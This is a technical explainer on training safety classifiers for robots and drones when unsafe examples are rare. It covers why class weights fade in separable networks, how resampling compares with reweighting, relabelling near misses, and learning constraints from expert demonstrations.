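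One remedy is to raise a behaviour's weight during training whenever its loss is too far above a reference value. If the reference is unrealistically low for one behaviour, training concentrates on that behaviour and neglects the others. This could happen to a safety classifier with the rice bottle. The camera cannot show whether the bottle is full, so some spills stay unpredictable however much weight they get, and the extra weight would mostly produce false alarms on empty bottles. To set a realistic reference, Parekh and colleagues propose estimating the best achievable loss for each behaviour during training. They developed this method for policies that choose actions, so its value for classifiers that label states still needs to be tested.

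## Do class weights still work in neural networks, and is resampling better?

Class weights often have less effect in neural networks than the formulas would lead you to expect. The formulas apply to a classifier that must trade errors on one class against errors on the other, but a large network can often fit every training example. If training then continues for long enough, the boundary between safe and unsafe ends up in the same place whatever the weights. Weights keep their effect if training stops early, if a penalty keeps the parameters small, or if the model cannot separate the two classes. Resampling, which shows the network unsafe examples more often, makes training steadier than weighting does, but because it repeats the same examples, its effect also fades with long training.

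### Why the weights fade

Suppose a linear classifier is trained on data that a straight boundary can separate. Its cross-entropy loss on example $i$ is $\log(1+e^{-k d_i})$, where $k$ is the length of the parameter vector and $d_i$ is the example's distance from the boundary, positive if the example is on the correct side and negative otherwise.

Once every example is on the correct side, increasing $k$ leaves the boundary where it is and lowers every loss. No finite $k$ gives the lowest loss, so gradient descent keeps raising it. When $k d_i$ is large, the loss is very close to $e^{-k d_i}$, and a class weight $w_i$ turns it into

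$$w_i\,e^{-k d_i} = e^{-k\left(d_i - \frac{\ln w_i}{k}\right)}.$$

A weight above 1 therefore has the same effect as moving the example closer to the boundary by $(\ln w_i)/k$. For a weight of 19 this is $2.94/k$, which shrinks towards zero as $k$ grows.

Meanwhile, the examples nearest the boundary come to dominate the loss. At $k = 20$, an example at distance 1 contributes about 22,000 times as much as one at distance 1.5, far more than a weight of 19 can offset. To lower the loss further, training has to move the boundary away from the nearest examples on both sides. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) showed that the boundary approaches the maximum-margin boundary, the one whose nearest examples are as far away as possible. The maximum-margin boundary depends only on where the examples lie, so no set of finite, positive weights can change it.

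Suppose the nearest safe example has a feature value of 0 and the nearest unsafe one a value of 2, so that the maximum-margin boundary is at 1. If only these two examples matter and the unsafe one has weight $w$, the best boundary for a given $k$ is about $1 - (\ln w)/(2k)$:

| Parameter size $k$ | Boundary, weight 1 | Boundary, weight 19 | Boundary, weight 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
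| 10 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, worked out how fast this happens. For a linear classifier after $t$ training steps, the gap between the current direction of the parameters and the maximum-margin direction is at most a constant times

$$\frac{\log n + D_{KL}(p^*\,\|\,w) + M}{\gamma^*\,\log t}.$$

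Here $n$ is the number of examples, $M$ limits how extreme the weights can be, and $\gamma^*$ is the largest possible margin. The term $D_{KL}(p^*\|w)$ measures how far the weights $w$ differ from $p^*$, a set of weights concentrated on the examples nearest the boundary. The weights appear only in the numerator, so they change how fast training converges but not the solution it converges to. Convergence is slow with any weights, because halving the bound requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million.

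Xu, Ye and Ruan also proved a version for neural networks that separate their training data. As the penalty on the parameters shrinks toward zero, the network's margin approaches the same maximum whatever the class weights. The proof requires that scaling all the parameters scales the output by a power of the same factor. This rules out bias terms, so the proof covers most practical networks only approximately.

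The maximum-margin boundary still depends on how many examples each class has. In the version of the running example where the classes hardly overlap, safe scores average 0 and unsafe scores average 6. The highest score among 950 safe examples averages about 3.23, and the lowest among 50 unsafe examples averages about 3.75. The maximum-margin boundary is midway between them, at about 3.49, while the cutoff that treats the classes equally is 3. The boundary is higher because the safe class has more examples, so its most extreme score tends to lie further from its average. The boundary also happens to match the cutoff of the ideal unweighted classifier. A developer who applies full class weights and then trains for too long would therefore lose most of the weights' benefit, with a miss rate of about 0.6 percent instead of 0.1 percent.

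### Cats, dogs and paraphrases

In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2019) tested whether the theory for linear classifiers also holds for ordinary networks. They trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs on 10,000 small photographs, half of cats and half of dogs, with weight ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the share of test images that the network called dogs followed the weights. After 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data), that share had no clear relation to the weights.

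Networks trained with different weights also mostly agreed on individual images. On average, 82 percent of the 17 weightings gave a test image the same label, compared with 78 percent of networks that differed only in their random starting point. These figures are not quite comparable, because Byrd and Lipton took a majority vote over nine random starts for each weighting before comparing the weightings, which removes some of the disagreement. The results still suggest that extreme weights changed the final network little.

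The effect of class weights took a long time to disappear. When Byrd and Lipton trained the language model BERT to recognise whether two sentences mean the same thing, the most extreme weightings needed more than 100 epochs to settle, whereas developers usually train BERT on such a task for three or four. In all the experiments, the differently weighted networks began to converge only long after they had fitted every training example. Training a safety classifier on a normal schedule may therefore stop while the class weights still matter, but the developer can't work out how much they matter from the weight ratio alone.

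In the experiment closest to the problem of rare failures, Byrd and Lipton made the classes unequal by removing some of the cat images or some of the dog images, then weighted the loss to compensate. The network still favoured the larger class, as the maximum-margin argument predicts. Vo (2025), in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, repeated the test with ratios from 4:1 to 16:1 and also found that weighting did not help. When the classes were equal and the weight ratios went up to 128:1, the effect of the weights on Vo's network had disappeared by about epoch 230.

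### When the model cannot separate the classes

If no setting of the parameters classifies every training example correctly, making all the scores larger eventually raises the loss, because the classifier becomes more confident in its mistakes. The best parameters are then finite, and they depend on the class weights. Xu, Ye and Ruan prove this for linear classifiers by splitting the data into a part that a straight boundary can separate and a part that it cannot. The class weights determine the solution on the second part.

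Vo shows the difference on artificial data shaped like two interlocking crescents. Logistic regression cannot separate the crescents with a straight line, and after 10,000 epochs its boundary still depended on the class weights. A network with one hidden layer separated them completely, and its boundary ended up in about the same place whatever the class weights were.

One of Vo's results seems to contradict this pattern. When one crescent had ten times as many points as the other, weighting the loss clearly improved both the network and the logistic regression, even at epoch 10,000. The most likely explanation is that training was still far from its limit. Vo used a learning rate of about 0.0001 on artificial data, and convergence is slow even at higher rates. A longer run would show whether the benefit lasts.

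Class weights can lose their effect even when safe and unsafe states overlap in the real world. Byrd and Lipton flipped 5 percent of the training labels in each class, so no rule could classify every new image correctly. The weights still had little lasting effect, because the network memorised the wrong labels too. Similarly, camera images of full and empty opaque bottles look alike, but a large network could use tiny differences in lighting to fit both. A classifier with few parameters and thousands of training examples is much less able to do this. The logistic regressions for ovarian tumours were of this kind, so balancing had a lasting effect on them.

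Many safety classifiers lie between these extremes, with a small output layer trained on features from a large, fixed network. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) analyses this setting for a squared loss. Let $\delta$ be the ratio of output-layer parameters to training examples. If $\delta$ is larger than twice the rare class's share of the data, the rare class has a higher error rate than the common class at every weight ratio. When 5 percent of the examples are unsafe, this happens once $\delta$ exceeds 0.1. Below that limit, a weight can equalise the two error rates, but it has to take $\delta$ into account. On artificial data, such a weight gave a much lower error on the worse class than the usual weight, which is best only with unlimited data.

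### Stopping early

In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) examined what class weights do before their effect fades. They trained a three-layer convolutional network on four handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, with 100 images for each of two digits and 10 for each of the other two. Without weights, the network learned to tell the two common digits apart by step 40, common digits from rare ones by step 150, and the two rare digits apart only at step 183. With inverse-frequency weights, it classified all four about equally well by step 70. Accuracy on new images of the rare digits also rose much earlier.

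To explain this, they analysed a simpler model with a squared loss, in which training can adjust the features of each example freely. The model learns the three distinctions separately, and the time each one takes is inversely proportional to a number that measures how strongly it shows in the table of labels. Distinctions that involve more examples have larger numbers, so the model learns them first. If common classes are $R$ times as large as rare ones, the delay between the first and the last distinction, as a multiple of the time to learn the first, is

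$$\sqrt{R} - 1\ \text{ without weights}, \qquad \frac{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{R+1}}{\sqrt{R}+1} - 1\ \text{ with weights}.$$

Class weights cut the delay from 2.16 to 0.13 at a ratio of 10, and would cut it from 7.7 to 0.28 at a ratio of 76. With weights, the delay can never exceed 0.42. The model reaches the same final state with or without them.

These formulas assume weights proportional to the inverse square root of class size, but the digit experiment used the full inverse. A more serious limit for safety classifiers is that the explanation needs at least four classes. With only "safe" and "unsafe", the model has one distinction to learn, so there is no learning order for the weights to correct. Weights can still help a two-class network early in training by cancelling the pull towards "safe", but the digit experiment does not measure that benefit.

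With early stopping, the effect of a weight also depends on how long the network trains. In the table of boundaries above, a weight of 19 puts the boundary at 0.71 when $k$ is 5 and at 0.93 when $k$ is 20. Byrd and Lipton ask whether any principled way to choose the stopping time exists, and neither the theory nor the digit experiment provides one. A developer can only measure misses and false alarms on held-out recordings during training.

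### Penalties and class-dependent margins

L2 regularisation adds a penalty on the sum of the squared parameters, which stops $k$ from growing without limit. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments on cats and dogs, a penalty coefficient of 0.001 restored part of the effect of the class weights. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not restore it, presumably because it does not penalise large parameters. Batch normalisation rescales the outputs of each layer. A residual network that used it still responded to the class weights after 1,000 epochs, while the same network without it behaved like the others. Byrd and Lipton could not establish why batch normalisation made this difference.

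The penalty has the same problem as early stopping, because the effect of a weight now depends on the strength of the penalty, which developers usually choose for other reasons. The penalty may also fail on imbalanced classes, where developers need it most. Vo found that L2 regularisation restored the effect of weights when classes were balanced but made no difference when they were imbalanced, and suspects that the varying size of the training sets played a part.

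A class-dependent margin changes the boundary that training converges to, requiring it to stay further from unsafe examples than from safe ones. Zhao and Thrampoulidis cite earlier work by Kini and colleagues, which found that a correction can still work in networks that separate their data if it applies to the scores instead of multiplying the loss. However, adding a constant to the score, as logit adjustment does, only multiplies $e^{-s}$ by a constant. Once the scores are large, this is equivalent to a class weight, and its effect fades in the same way unless something limits the size of the scores.

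Multiplying the score does have a lasting effect. Suppose the loss uses only half the score of each unsafe example. In the example with the nearest points at 0 and 2, and the boundary at $b$, the two losses are now close to $e^{-kb}$ and $e^{-k(2-b)/2}$. As $k$ grows, the best boundary approaches the point where the exponents are equal:

$$b = \frac{2-b}{2} \quad\Rightarrow\quad b = \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

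The boundary is then twice as far from the unsafe example as from the safe one, however long training lasts.

Large scores also weaken the correction that subtracts a known constant from the log-odds after training. At $k = 100$, a shift of 2.94 moves the boundary by only 0.03. A threshold chosen on held-out recordings doesn't have this problem, because it is set using the scores the network actually produces.

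### Balanced minibatches

Balanced minibatches, like those Pham and colleagues used for their maze, produce the same gradient as class weights on average, but the individual gradients vary less.

An, Ying and Zhu (2020), in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*, calculated the difference. Let $f_c$ be the share of class $c$ in the data, $a_c$ the share that it should have in the loss, and $g_c$ its gradient. For a single random example, the average squared gradient is

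$$\sum_c a_c\,g_c^2\ \text{ with resampling}, \qquad \sum_c \frac{a_c^2}{f_c}\,g_c^2\ \text{ with weighting}.$$

The variance is the average squared gradient minus the square of the average gradient, and the average gradient is the same for both methods. Suppose 5 percent of examples are unsafe and both classes should count equally. In the average squared gradient, the squared unsafe gradient is multiplied by 0.5 with resampling and by 5 with weighting. Near the best boundary, where the two classes' gradients are equal in size and opposite in direction, weighting has 5.3 times the variance of resampling. At 76 safe examples to one unsafe, it has about 19.5 times the variance. The developer could compensate by increasing the batch size by the same factor.

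High variance can push training away from a good solution. An and colleagues show this with a loss that has one parameter and two valleys, each belonging to one group of examples. The better valley belongs to a group that should make up 60 percent of the loss but supplies only 10 percent of the data. At a learning rate of 0.5, weighted training started near the bottom of the better valley and jumped to the worse one within a few steps, while resampled training stayed in the better valley. Under their stability conditions, weighted training can stay there only at learning rates up to 0.33, compared with 2 for resampled training. This sixfold difference equals the weight on the underrepresented group. The example is artificial, but they also report that resampling did better in experiments on regression, classification and reinforcement learning.

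Balanced minibatches repeat the few unsafe examples often. With 950 safe examples, 50 unsafe ones and batches of 64, each unsafe example appears about once every 1.5 batches and each safe example about once every 30. At that rate, the network can quickly memorise the 50 unsafe examples. Class weights do not avoid this, because each unsafe example appears less often but counts for more each time, so its total influence is the same.

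Repeating examples does not change the maximum-margin boundary either, since a copy lies in the same place as the original. But copying rare images improved results in the study of convolutional networks, which suggests that ordinary training often stops well short of that boundary.

Discarding safe examples moves the boundary because it removes some of the points that determine it. In the example with averages 0 and 6, keeping a random 50 of the 950 safe examples lowers the highest safe score from about 3.23 to 2.25 on average. The midpoint falls from 3.49 to 3, where the balanced cutoff should be. This fits Byrd and Lipton's finding that the class sizes in the training set affected predictions when weights did not. They suggest discarding examples as an alternative to weighting if the dataset is large enough, but it rarely is when failures are scarce.

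### Two buffers for a walking robot

A policy fails less often as it improves, so a classifier trained mostly on recent behaviour may become worse at recognising failures. To address this, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, stored safe and unsafe examples in separate buffers and drew a fixed share of each batch from each buffer.

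Their classifier judges whether a step is unsafe, meaning that a simulated four-legged robot will have a failure that ends the episode within a set number of steps. They drew 20 percent of each batch from the safe buffer and 80 percent from the unsafe one, so the rare class became a large majority. In the running example with averages 0 and 2, an ideal classifier trained on this mix would put its cutoff at 0.31, missing 4.5 percent of unsafe states and raising false alarms on 38 percent of safe ones. With 5 percent of states unsafe in use, this cutoff would be right only if a miss were 76 times as bad as a false alarm.

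A second rule reduces the ratio. Ju and colleagues multiply the loss on an unsafe step by 0.95 for every step before the failure, because the label is less reliable earlier on, when the robot might still have recovered. With a horizon of 25 steps, which worked best in their tests, the earliest unsafe steps count less than a third as much as the failure. If the unsafe buffer covers the horizon evenly, the unsafe class has about 2.3 times the total weight of the safe class instead of four times. Their list of settings gives a horizon of only 5 steps, which would make the ratio about 3.6.

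The researchers compared the classifier with one modelled on SafeFall, an existing method for predicting falls. Under unexpected pushes on flat ground, the new classifier missed 8 percent of failures, compared with 17 percent for the SafeFall version, and warned 30 steps ahead instead of 12. It also raised more false alarms, 7.4 percent against 1.6 percent. On uneven ground it again missed fewer failures and raised more false alarms. Training on mostly unsafe batches would produce this pattern, but the two classifiers also differ in their labels, and the new one averages the more pessimistic members of a group of five networks. The reported accuracies, around 62 percent for both on flat ground, are far too low to be consistent with the error rates, so the exact figures may be unreliable.

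Ju and colleagues keep the 20 to 80 sampling split in all their experiments. They vary the horizon, compare a classifier that receives only the state with one that also receives the action, and test the SafeFall version. The complete system kept the robot upright more often than a policy without a safety filter. It would take a comparison in which only the ratio changes to show how much the two buffers contributed and whether an even split would have done as well.

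### Relabelling suspicious safe examples

Ayotunde and colleagues relabeled some of the safe windows as unsafe in the drone flights with 76 safe windows for each unsafe one, choosing windows in which the drone flew erratically. This adds unsafe examples that differ from the existing ones, which weighting and copying don't do.

The method first trains a small network to score how erratic each window is. Its inputs are the mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum of the drone's heading and of each position coordinate, and its targets come from experts who had annotated some of the flights. The method then compares each safe window with the other safe windows. If its score is $z$ standard deviations above their average, the window becomes unsafe with probability

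$$\max\big(0,\ \tanh(z - \tau)\big),$$

where $\tau$ is a tuning constant, set to 3 for the drones. A window at $z = 3$ keeps its label, one at 3.5 changes with probability 0.46, and one at 4 with probability 0.76. This changed about 1,450 labels and raised the unsafe share from 1.3 to 3.4 percent. The safety classifier then trained on the new labels, while the test set kept the original ones.

The researchers compared this with 14 other ways of rebalancing the data, using the same type of recurrent network each time. The table shows some of the results, averaged over 30 runs. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and the share of unsafe windows caught, so it is high only when both are high.

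| Training method | Drones: unsafe caught | Drones: precision | Drones: F1 | Drones: AUROC | Forest robot: F1 | Forest robot: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 49.8% | 87.3% | 0.633 | 0.939 | 0.450 | 0.686 |
| Class weights | 50.3% | 84.0% | 0.627 | 0.931 | 0.437 | 0.681 |
| Discarding safe windows | 59.2% | 43.8% | 0.499 | 0.917 | 0.485 | 0.725 |
| Larger margin for the unsafe class, late weights | 50.7% | 82.2% | 0.623 | 0.927 | 0.499 | 0.741 |
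| Relabelling | 81.4% | 79.2% | 0.801 | 0.972 | 0.522 | 0.806 |

Relabelling cut the share of unsafe windows missed on the drones from half to less than a fifth, though precision fell modestly. The AUROC also rose, so the method did more than move the threshold. The gains on the forest robot are less certain because its test set had only 22 unsafe windows.

The table provides almost no evidence about class weights, however. Ayotunde and colleagues used the effective-number formula with $\beta = 0.99$, which assumes 100 distinct prototypes per class. Both drone classes have many more examples than that, so the formula gave them nearly equal weights, whereas inverse-frequency weights would have differed by a factor of 76. The forest robot's weights were almost equal as well. The two methods that did change the balance had mixed results. Discarding safe windows until the classes were equal left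 only about 800 of the drones' roughly 61,000 safe windows and caused many false alarms, but it helped on the forest robot, where the original ratio was about three to one. The larger margin also helped only on the robot.

The relabelled drone windows came within 1.9 metres of an obstacle on average, just outside the 1.5-metre limit, while the other safe windows averaged 10.9 metres. The method therefore picked out near misses, which in effect widened the definition of danger during training. The expert annotations also gave it information that the other rebalancing methods lacked. That information alone does not explain the gain, since adding the same scores to the classifier's inputs raised F1 only to 0.645.

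The result also depends on the tuning constant $\tau$. On the drones, F1 was 0.755 at $\tau = 2.5$, 0.801 at 3 and 0.678 at 3.5, although the AUROC stayed above 0.95 throughout. The experiments lack a comparison with a simpler method, labelling everything within 2 metres of an obstacle as unsafe and training on those labels. The developers could have done this because they knew the distance to the nearest obstacle in every training window. If this worked equally well, a developer with a measurable safety limit could train with a stricter limit and would not need a model of erratic flight.

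## What can be done when few or no unsafe examples were recorded?

If the recordings contain no failures, class weights cannot help, because there are no unsafe examples to weight. The developer has to construct an unsafe class, usually from behaviour that would have been rewarded but the expert avoided. The developer also decides how much of this data to generate, so the class ratio does not show how often failures happen. A bigger problem is that many of the examples constructed as unsafe are actually safe.

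### What an expert's detour reveals

If an expert takes a long route to a goal, the shorter routes probably break some rule. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) turned this idea into a method in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*. They assume they know what the expert is trying to minimise, such as path length, and how the robot can move. If the expert's route has the lowest value of any safe route, then any route with a lower value that the robot could follow must pass through at least one unsafe state. Their algorithm samples such routes and uses them as unsafe examples.

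They illustrate the benefit on a grid of 25 cells, in which the unsafe cells form a U. Each cell could be safe or unsafe, so there are $2^{25}$, or about 34 million, possible unsafe sets. The table shows how many of them are consistent with the evidence:

| Demonstrations | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe routes only | 262,144 | 4,096 | 1,024 | 256 |
| Safe routes and inferred unsafe routes | 11,648 | 48 | 12 | 3 |

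Every cell on a demonstrated route is safe. The four demonstrated routes cover 17 cells, leaving eight unknown cells and $2^8 = 256$ ways to label them safe or unsafe. Any route that scores better on the task objective than a demonstrated one must contain at least one unsafe cell. Together, these better routes rule out all but three labelings, which differ only in two cells, at least one of which must be unsafe. More demonstrations would not settle which one, because no better route passes through just one of them.

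A long route that contains an unsafe state somewhere is weak evidence about whether any particular state is unsafe. Chou and colleagues therefore also sample routes that differ from the demonstration at only a few points. If a sampled route differs at a single point and does better on the task's objective than the demonstration, that point must be unsafe.

This reasoning can prove that states are unsafe only near the edge of an unsafe region. If the robot moves at most 10 centimetres per time step, those states lie within 10 centimetres of the boundary. A route through the middle of a large obstacle contains several unsafe states, and the method cannot identify which of them broke the rule. Straight stretches of a shortest path provide no unsafe examples, because no shorter route exists.

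The class ratio has no effect here because the algorithm looks for an unsafe set that satisfies every example exactly. The set must fit a single safe route even if there are a thousand unsafe ones. The ratio starts to matter when a loss replaces these strict requirements, as it must when the expert is imperfect. For demonstrations by people steering a simulated car, Chou and colleagues treated a route as certainly unsafe only if its cost was below 90 percent of the demonstrated route's cost. Between 90 and 100 percent, they lowered the probability steadily to zero, so a route at 95 percent had a 50 percent chance of being unsafe.

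### A classifier between the expert and a reward seeker

Inverse constraint learning applies the same idea to robots with too many possible routes to list. The developer trains a policy to maximize a known reward, then trains a classifier to distinguish the states this policy visits from the states the expert visits. States that only the policy visits are probably forbidden. The developer then retrains the policy to avoid them, collects new data and updates the classifier, repeating these steps until the policy behaves like the expert.

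Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) proved in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that, under ideal conditions, the resulting classifier marks every state from which failure is inevitable, as well as the failures themselves. For example, a car heading for a tree too fast to brake or swerve has not crashed yet, but a careful driver would never be in that position, so safe demonstrations cannot distinguish it from a crash.

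This is useful for a safety filter, which must detect when it is about to be too late to intervene. The Skittles filter needed a second function for this. But the labels depend on the machine that produced the demonstrations. A car with better brakes could safely enter some states the classifier labels unsafe, and a heavier car could crash from states it labels safe.

In their proof, Qadri and colleagues use a loss that compares one policy state $s^+$ with one expert state $s^-$ at a time:

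$$-\log \frac{1}{1+e^{-(c(s^+)-c(s^-))}},$$

where $c$ is the danger score. Each pair has one state from each class, so the class sizes don't affect the balance. The loss also depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 10 to every score would leave it unchanged, so the developer has to choose a threshold separately.

### How the ratio and the threshold interact

Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, applied this approach to four simulated tasks. Their reward seeker is a reference controller, which heads for the goal and ignores safety, combined with a filter that blocks whatever the current constraint forbids. They train the constraint function $c$ to be 1 on the states that this filtered controller visits and −1 on the expert's states:

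$$\sum_{\text{controller states}} (1-c(x))^2 \;+\; \sum_{\text{expert states}} (1+c(x))^2.$$

This loss is a sum, like Tabbara and colleagues' hinge loss, so the larger class has more influence. Suppose the controller visits a small region $a$ times and the expert visits it $b$ times. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best value of $c$ in that region:

$$c = \frac{a-b}{a+b}.$$

Yang and Sibai call a state unsafe if $c$ is at least a threshold $\delta$, which is equivalent to

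$$\frac{a}{b} \ge \frac{1+\delta}{1-\delta}.$$

They used $\delta = 0.6$ for two of the tasks, which requires four controller visits for every expert visit before a state is forbidden. For the other two they used 0.4 and 0.3, which require 2.3 and 1.9 controller visits. A developer who generated twice as many controller trajectories would double every $a$. With the threshold still at 0.6, the classifier would forbid states that had only twice as many controller visits as expert visits before the doubling. To keep the old boundary, the developer would have to raise $\delta$ to 0.78.

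Yang and Sibai found that results depended strongly on $\delta$, and they suggest trying several values on validation data. However, choosing the value with the fewest collisions requires recognising collisions. This is easy in a simulator with a known obstacle, but a developer who needs to learn the constraint may not be able to do it.

### From learned labels to a filter

The constraint function in Yang and Sibai's method only supplies labels. The final filter uses a second network, called a control barrier function, which is positive on safe states and negative on unsafe ones. The filter allows an action only if it doesn't reduce the function's value too quickly, and the limit gets stricter as the value approaches zero. Among the allowed actions, the filter picks the one closest to the reference controller's action.

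To train the barrier function, Yang and Sibai ran the reference controller without a filter and labelled the states it visited with the learned constraint. They left the filter off partly to balance the classes. Once the constraint has converged, a filtered controller rarely enters unsafe states, so its trajectories would contain few unsafe examples.

One alternative to using data from the unfiltered controller is to pool the filtered controller's trajectories from all earlier rounds. In a test where a simple robot had to steer around a circular obstacle, the unfiltered controller's data led to no collisions and a success rate of 80.6 percent, while the pooled data led to a collision rate of 2.2 percent and a success rate of 78.6 percent.

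This comparison is weak evidence about the class ratio. The two datasets also differ in which states they cover, and Yang and Sibai suspect that this caused the difference in results, because the early rounds used inaccurate constraints and visited states that the finished robot rarely meets. They didn't report the unsafe share of either dataset, or test data from the last round's filtered controller alone, which they expected to be unbalanced. Varying the ratio within the unfiltered controller's data would have been a more direct test.

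Their main experiment measures the cost of using learned labels. It compares barrier functions trained on learned labels with ones trained on true labels:

| Task | Collisions, learned labels | Collisions, true labels | Success, learned labels | Success, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple robot | 0% | 0% | 80.6% | 86.2% |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.2% | 0.6% | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Car at constant speed | 1.8% | 0.3% | 97.6% | 99.6% |
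| Quadrotor | 17.1% | 1.5% | 77.2% | 98.0% |

Learned labels worked nearly as well as true ones on the pendulum and the car, whose states have two and three dimensions. They worked much worse than true labels on the quadrotor, a small aircraft that had to avoid the ground and whose state has six dimensions.

About half of the quadrotor's extra collisions came from a shortcut in training. The full method retrains the barrier function in every round, but in these experiments Yang and Sibai trained it only at the end. Until then, they searched a coarse grid of actions for one that the current constraint allowed. Without the shortcut, the collision rate was 9.3 percent. The shortcut saved only about a fifth of the training time on this task. Errors in the learned labels presumably explain most of the remaining extra collisions.

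### Safe states in the unsafe class

A reward-seeking policy spends much of its time in safe states. It starts where the expert starts, often reaches the same goal, and may break a rule only briefly in between. Labelling all its states unsafe therefore puts many safe states in the unsafe class.

Suppose there are 200 expert states and 1,000 policy states, and that 600 of the policy states are safe and distributed over the safe region in the same way as the expert states. The safe region then contains 600 examples labelled unsafe and 200 labelled safe. With a pooled loss, the ideal classifier gives every safe state a 75 percent chance of being unsafe.

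A class-mean loss reduces this chance to $0.6/(1+0.6)$, or 37.5 percent, because it gives the 1,000 policy states the same total weight as the 200 expert states. Even if all the policy states were safe, the chance would only reach 50 percent. Equal class weights therefore have a justification here that they lack when the labels are correct, since they prevent a large amount of generated data from making the classifier forbid the whole safe region.

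The contamination also gets worse as training succeeds, because a policy that satisfies the constraint behaves like the expert, and nearly all the states it visits are safe.

### Subtracting the safe part

Positive-unlabelled learning treats the policy's states as a mixture of safe and unsafe states with unknown labels. The method calls the only class with labelled examples "positive", which here is the safe class.

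Let $\rho$ be the share of policy states that are safe, and $p$ the classifier's estimate that a state is unsafe. If the safe policy states have the same distribution as the expert's, the developer can estimate their contribution from the demonstrations and subtract it:

$$\rho\,\underset{\text{expert}}{\text{mean}}\big[-\log(1-p)\big] \;+\; \underset{\text{policy}}{\text{mean}}\big[-\log p\big] \;-\; \rho\,\underset{\text{expert}}{\text{mean}}\big[-\log p\big].$$

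The first term is the usual loss on safe examples. The second treats every policy state as unsafe, and the third subtracts the part of that loss that comes from safe states. On average, the total equals the cross-entropy the developer would get if every policy state were labeled correctly.

The formula needs a value for $\rho$, which nobody has measured. Suppose the true value is 0.6. If the developer assumes 0.4, a clearly safe state gets an estimated danger of 33 percent, which is too high but still below one half. If the developer assumes 0.2, the estimate is 67 percent and the classifier labels the whole safe region unsafe. An assumed value above 0.6 subtracts too much, and the loss has no minimum because it keeps falling as the classifier becomes more certain that safe states are safe.

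The third term can cause a large network to overfit even when the share is right. If the network can fit each demonstration state separately, training can push the estimated danger in those states towards zero without changing the output on the policy states, and the loss falls without limit. A very low training loss would then be a sign of overfitting.

*SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025) uses a version of this formula in one of its baseline methods. Its labelled examples are unsafe, so the two classes swap roles in the formula, and it treats the assumed share as a setting to tune.

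### Moving the threshold instead

The classifier in Peng and Billard (2024), *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay*, avoids the subtraction. It is an ordinary classifier, trained with a class-mean cross-entropy loss to distinguish expert states from policy states. Let $q(x)$ be its estimate that a state came from the expert, and let $f$ be the share of all safe examples that came from the expert. If every safe state is equally likely to have come from the expert, then

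$$q(x) = f \times P(\text{safe}\mid x).$$

A state is more likely safe than unsafe when $q(x)$ exceeds $0.5f$, so correcting for the contamination only requires a lower threshold.

Because the loss gives both datasets equal weight, $f$ equals $1/(1+\rho)$, which lies between 0.5 and 1. The theoretical threshold is therefore between 0.25 and 0.5. Peng and Billard treated the threshold as a tuning constant and used 0.2 in two environments and 0.3 in the third. 0.2 is below the theoretical range, which suggests the assumption behind the formula did not hold exactly.

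These thresholds are nearly the same as Yang and Sibai's. A threshold of 0.2 forbids a state if the policy visits it at least four times as often as the expert does, and a threshold of 0.3 lowers that ratio to 2.3. The only difference is that Peng and Billard's loss compares visits as shares of each dataset, so generating more policy data would not move the boundary.

The assumption can easily fail. For example, an expert may go round the right side of an obstacle while the policy aims straight through it. The expert then visits safe states that the policy never reaches, and the policy visits safe states just in front of the obstacle that the expert avoids. The classifier has no demonstrations in front of the obstacle, so it will tend to forbid that area too.

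Peng and Billard added two measures to keep the policy data informative. A filter discards policy trajectories that earn less than the matching demonstration, since a poor policy may enter safe places that an expert has no reason to visit. A memory buffer saves the states with the lowest $q$ from each round. Without this buffer, later policies that avoid a dangerous area add no new data from it, and the classifier can stop classifying it as unsafe. Ju and colleagues used a separate buffer of unsafe examples for a similar reason.

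The method was tested in three simulated environments, with 6 to 45 demonstrations. It recovered the forbidden region more accurately than an existing method in the environments with a pair of parallel walls and an irregular obstacle. In the third, which had a single straight wall, the two methods did about equally well. The buffer helped most with the irregular obstacle, where accuracy kept fluctuating without it. Some parts of that forbidden region were still wrong because the six demonstrations in that environment didn't cover them.

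Peng and Billard also repeated an experiment in which other researchers had found a plain classifier worse than a more elaborate method. Both methods had learned the forbidden region about equally well. But the plain classifier gave a value of 0.5 to states that the expert and the policy both visited, and the reinforcement learning algorithm penalised the policy for these states throughout training. When Peng and Billard counted only states with values below 0.2 as unsafe, the policy eventually earned as much reward as with the other method. The plain classifier had therefore done worse in the original experiment because of a poorly chosen threshold.

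### Giving expert-like behaviour less weight

Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, reduce the contamination by weighting policy trajectories by how much they differ from the expert's. They first train a model to estimate how probable each state-action pair is for the expert. A step counts as unusual if its negative log-probability is more than one standard deviation above the expert's average. A trajectory's weight is the share of its steps that are unusual, so a trajectory with 60 percent unusual steps has three times the weight of one with 20 percent.

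Because these weights are divided by their sum, they can shift influence from expert-like trajectories to unusual ones, but they can't reduce the total weight of the unsafe class. If every policy trajectory has become expert-like, the unsafe class has as much influence as before, although nearly everything in it is safe. Safe steps in a trajectory that later breaks a rule also keep that trajectory's full weight.

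In small test environments, the weighting made the constraint converge faster in two of the four cases and made little difference in another. Gaurav and colleagues describe the overall improvement as minor. Keeping policies from earlier rounds seems to have mattered more, since without them the method sometimes cycled on one grid.

### A few unsafe episodes and many unlabelled ones

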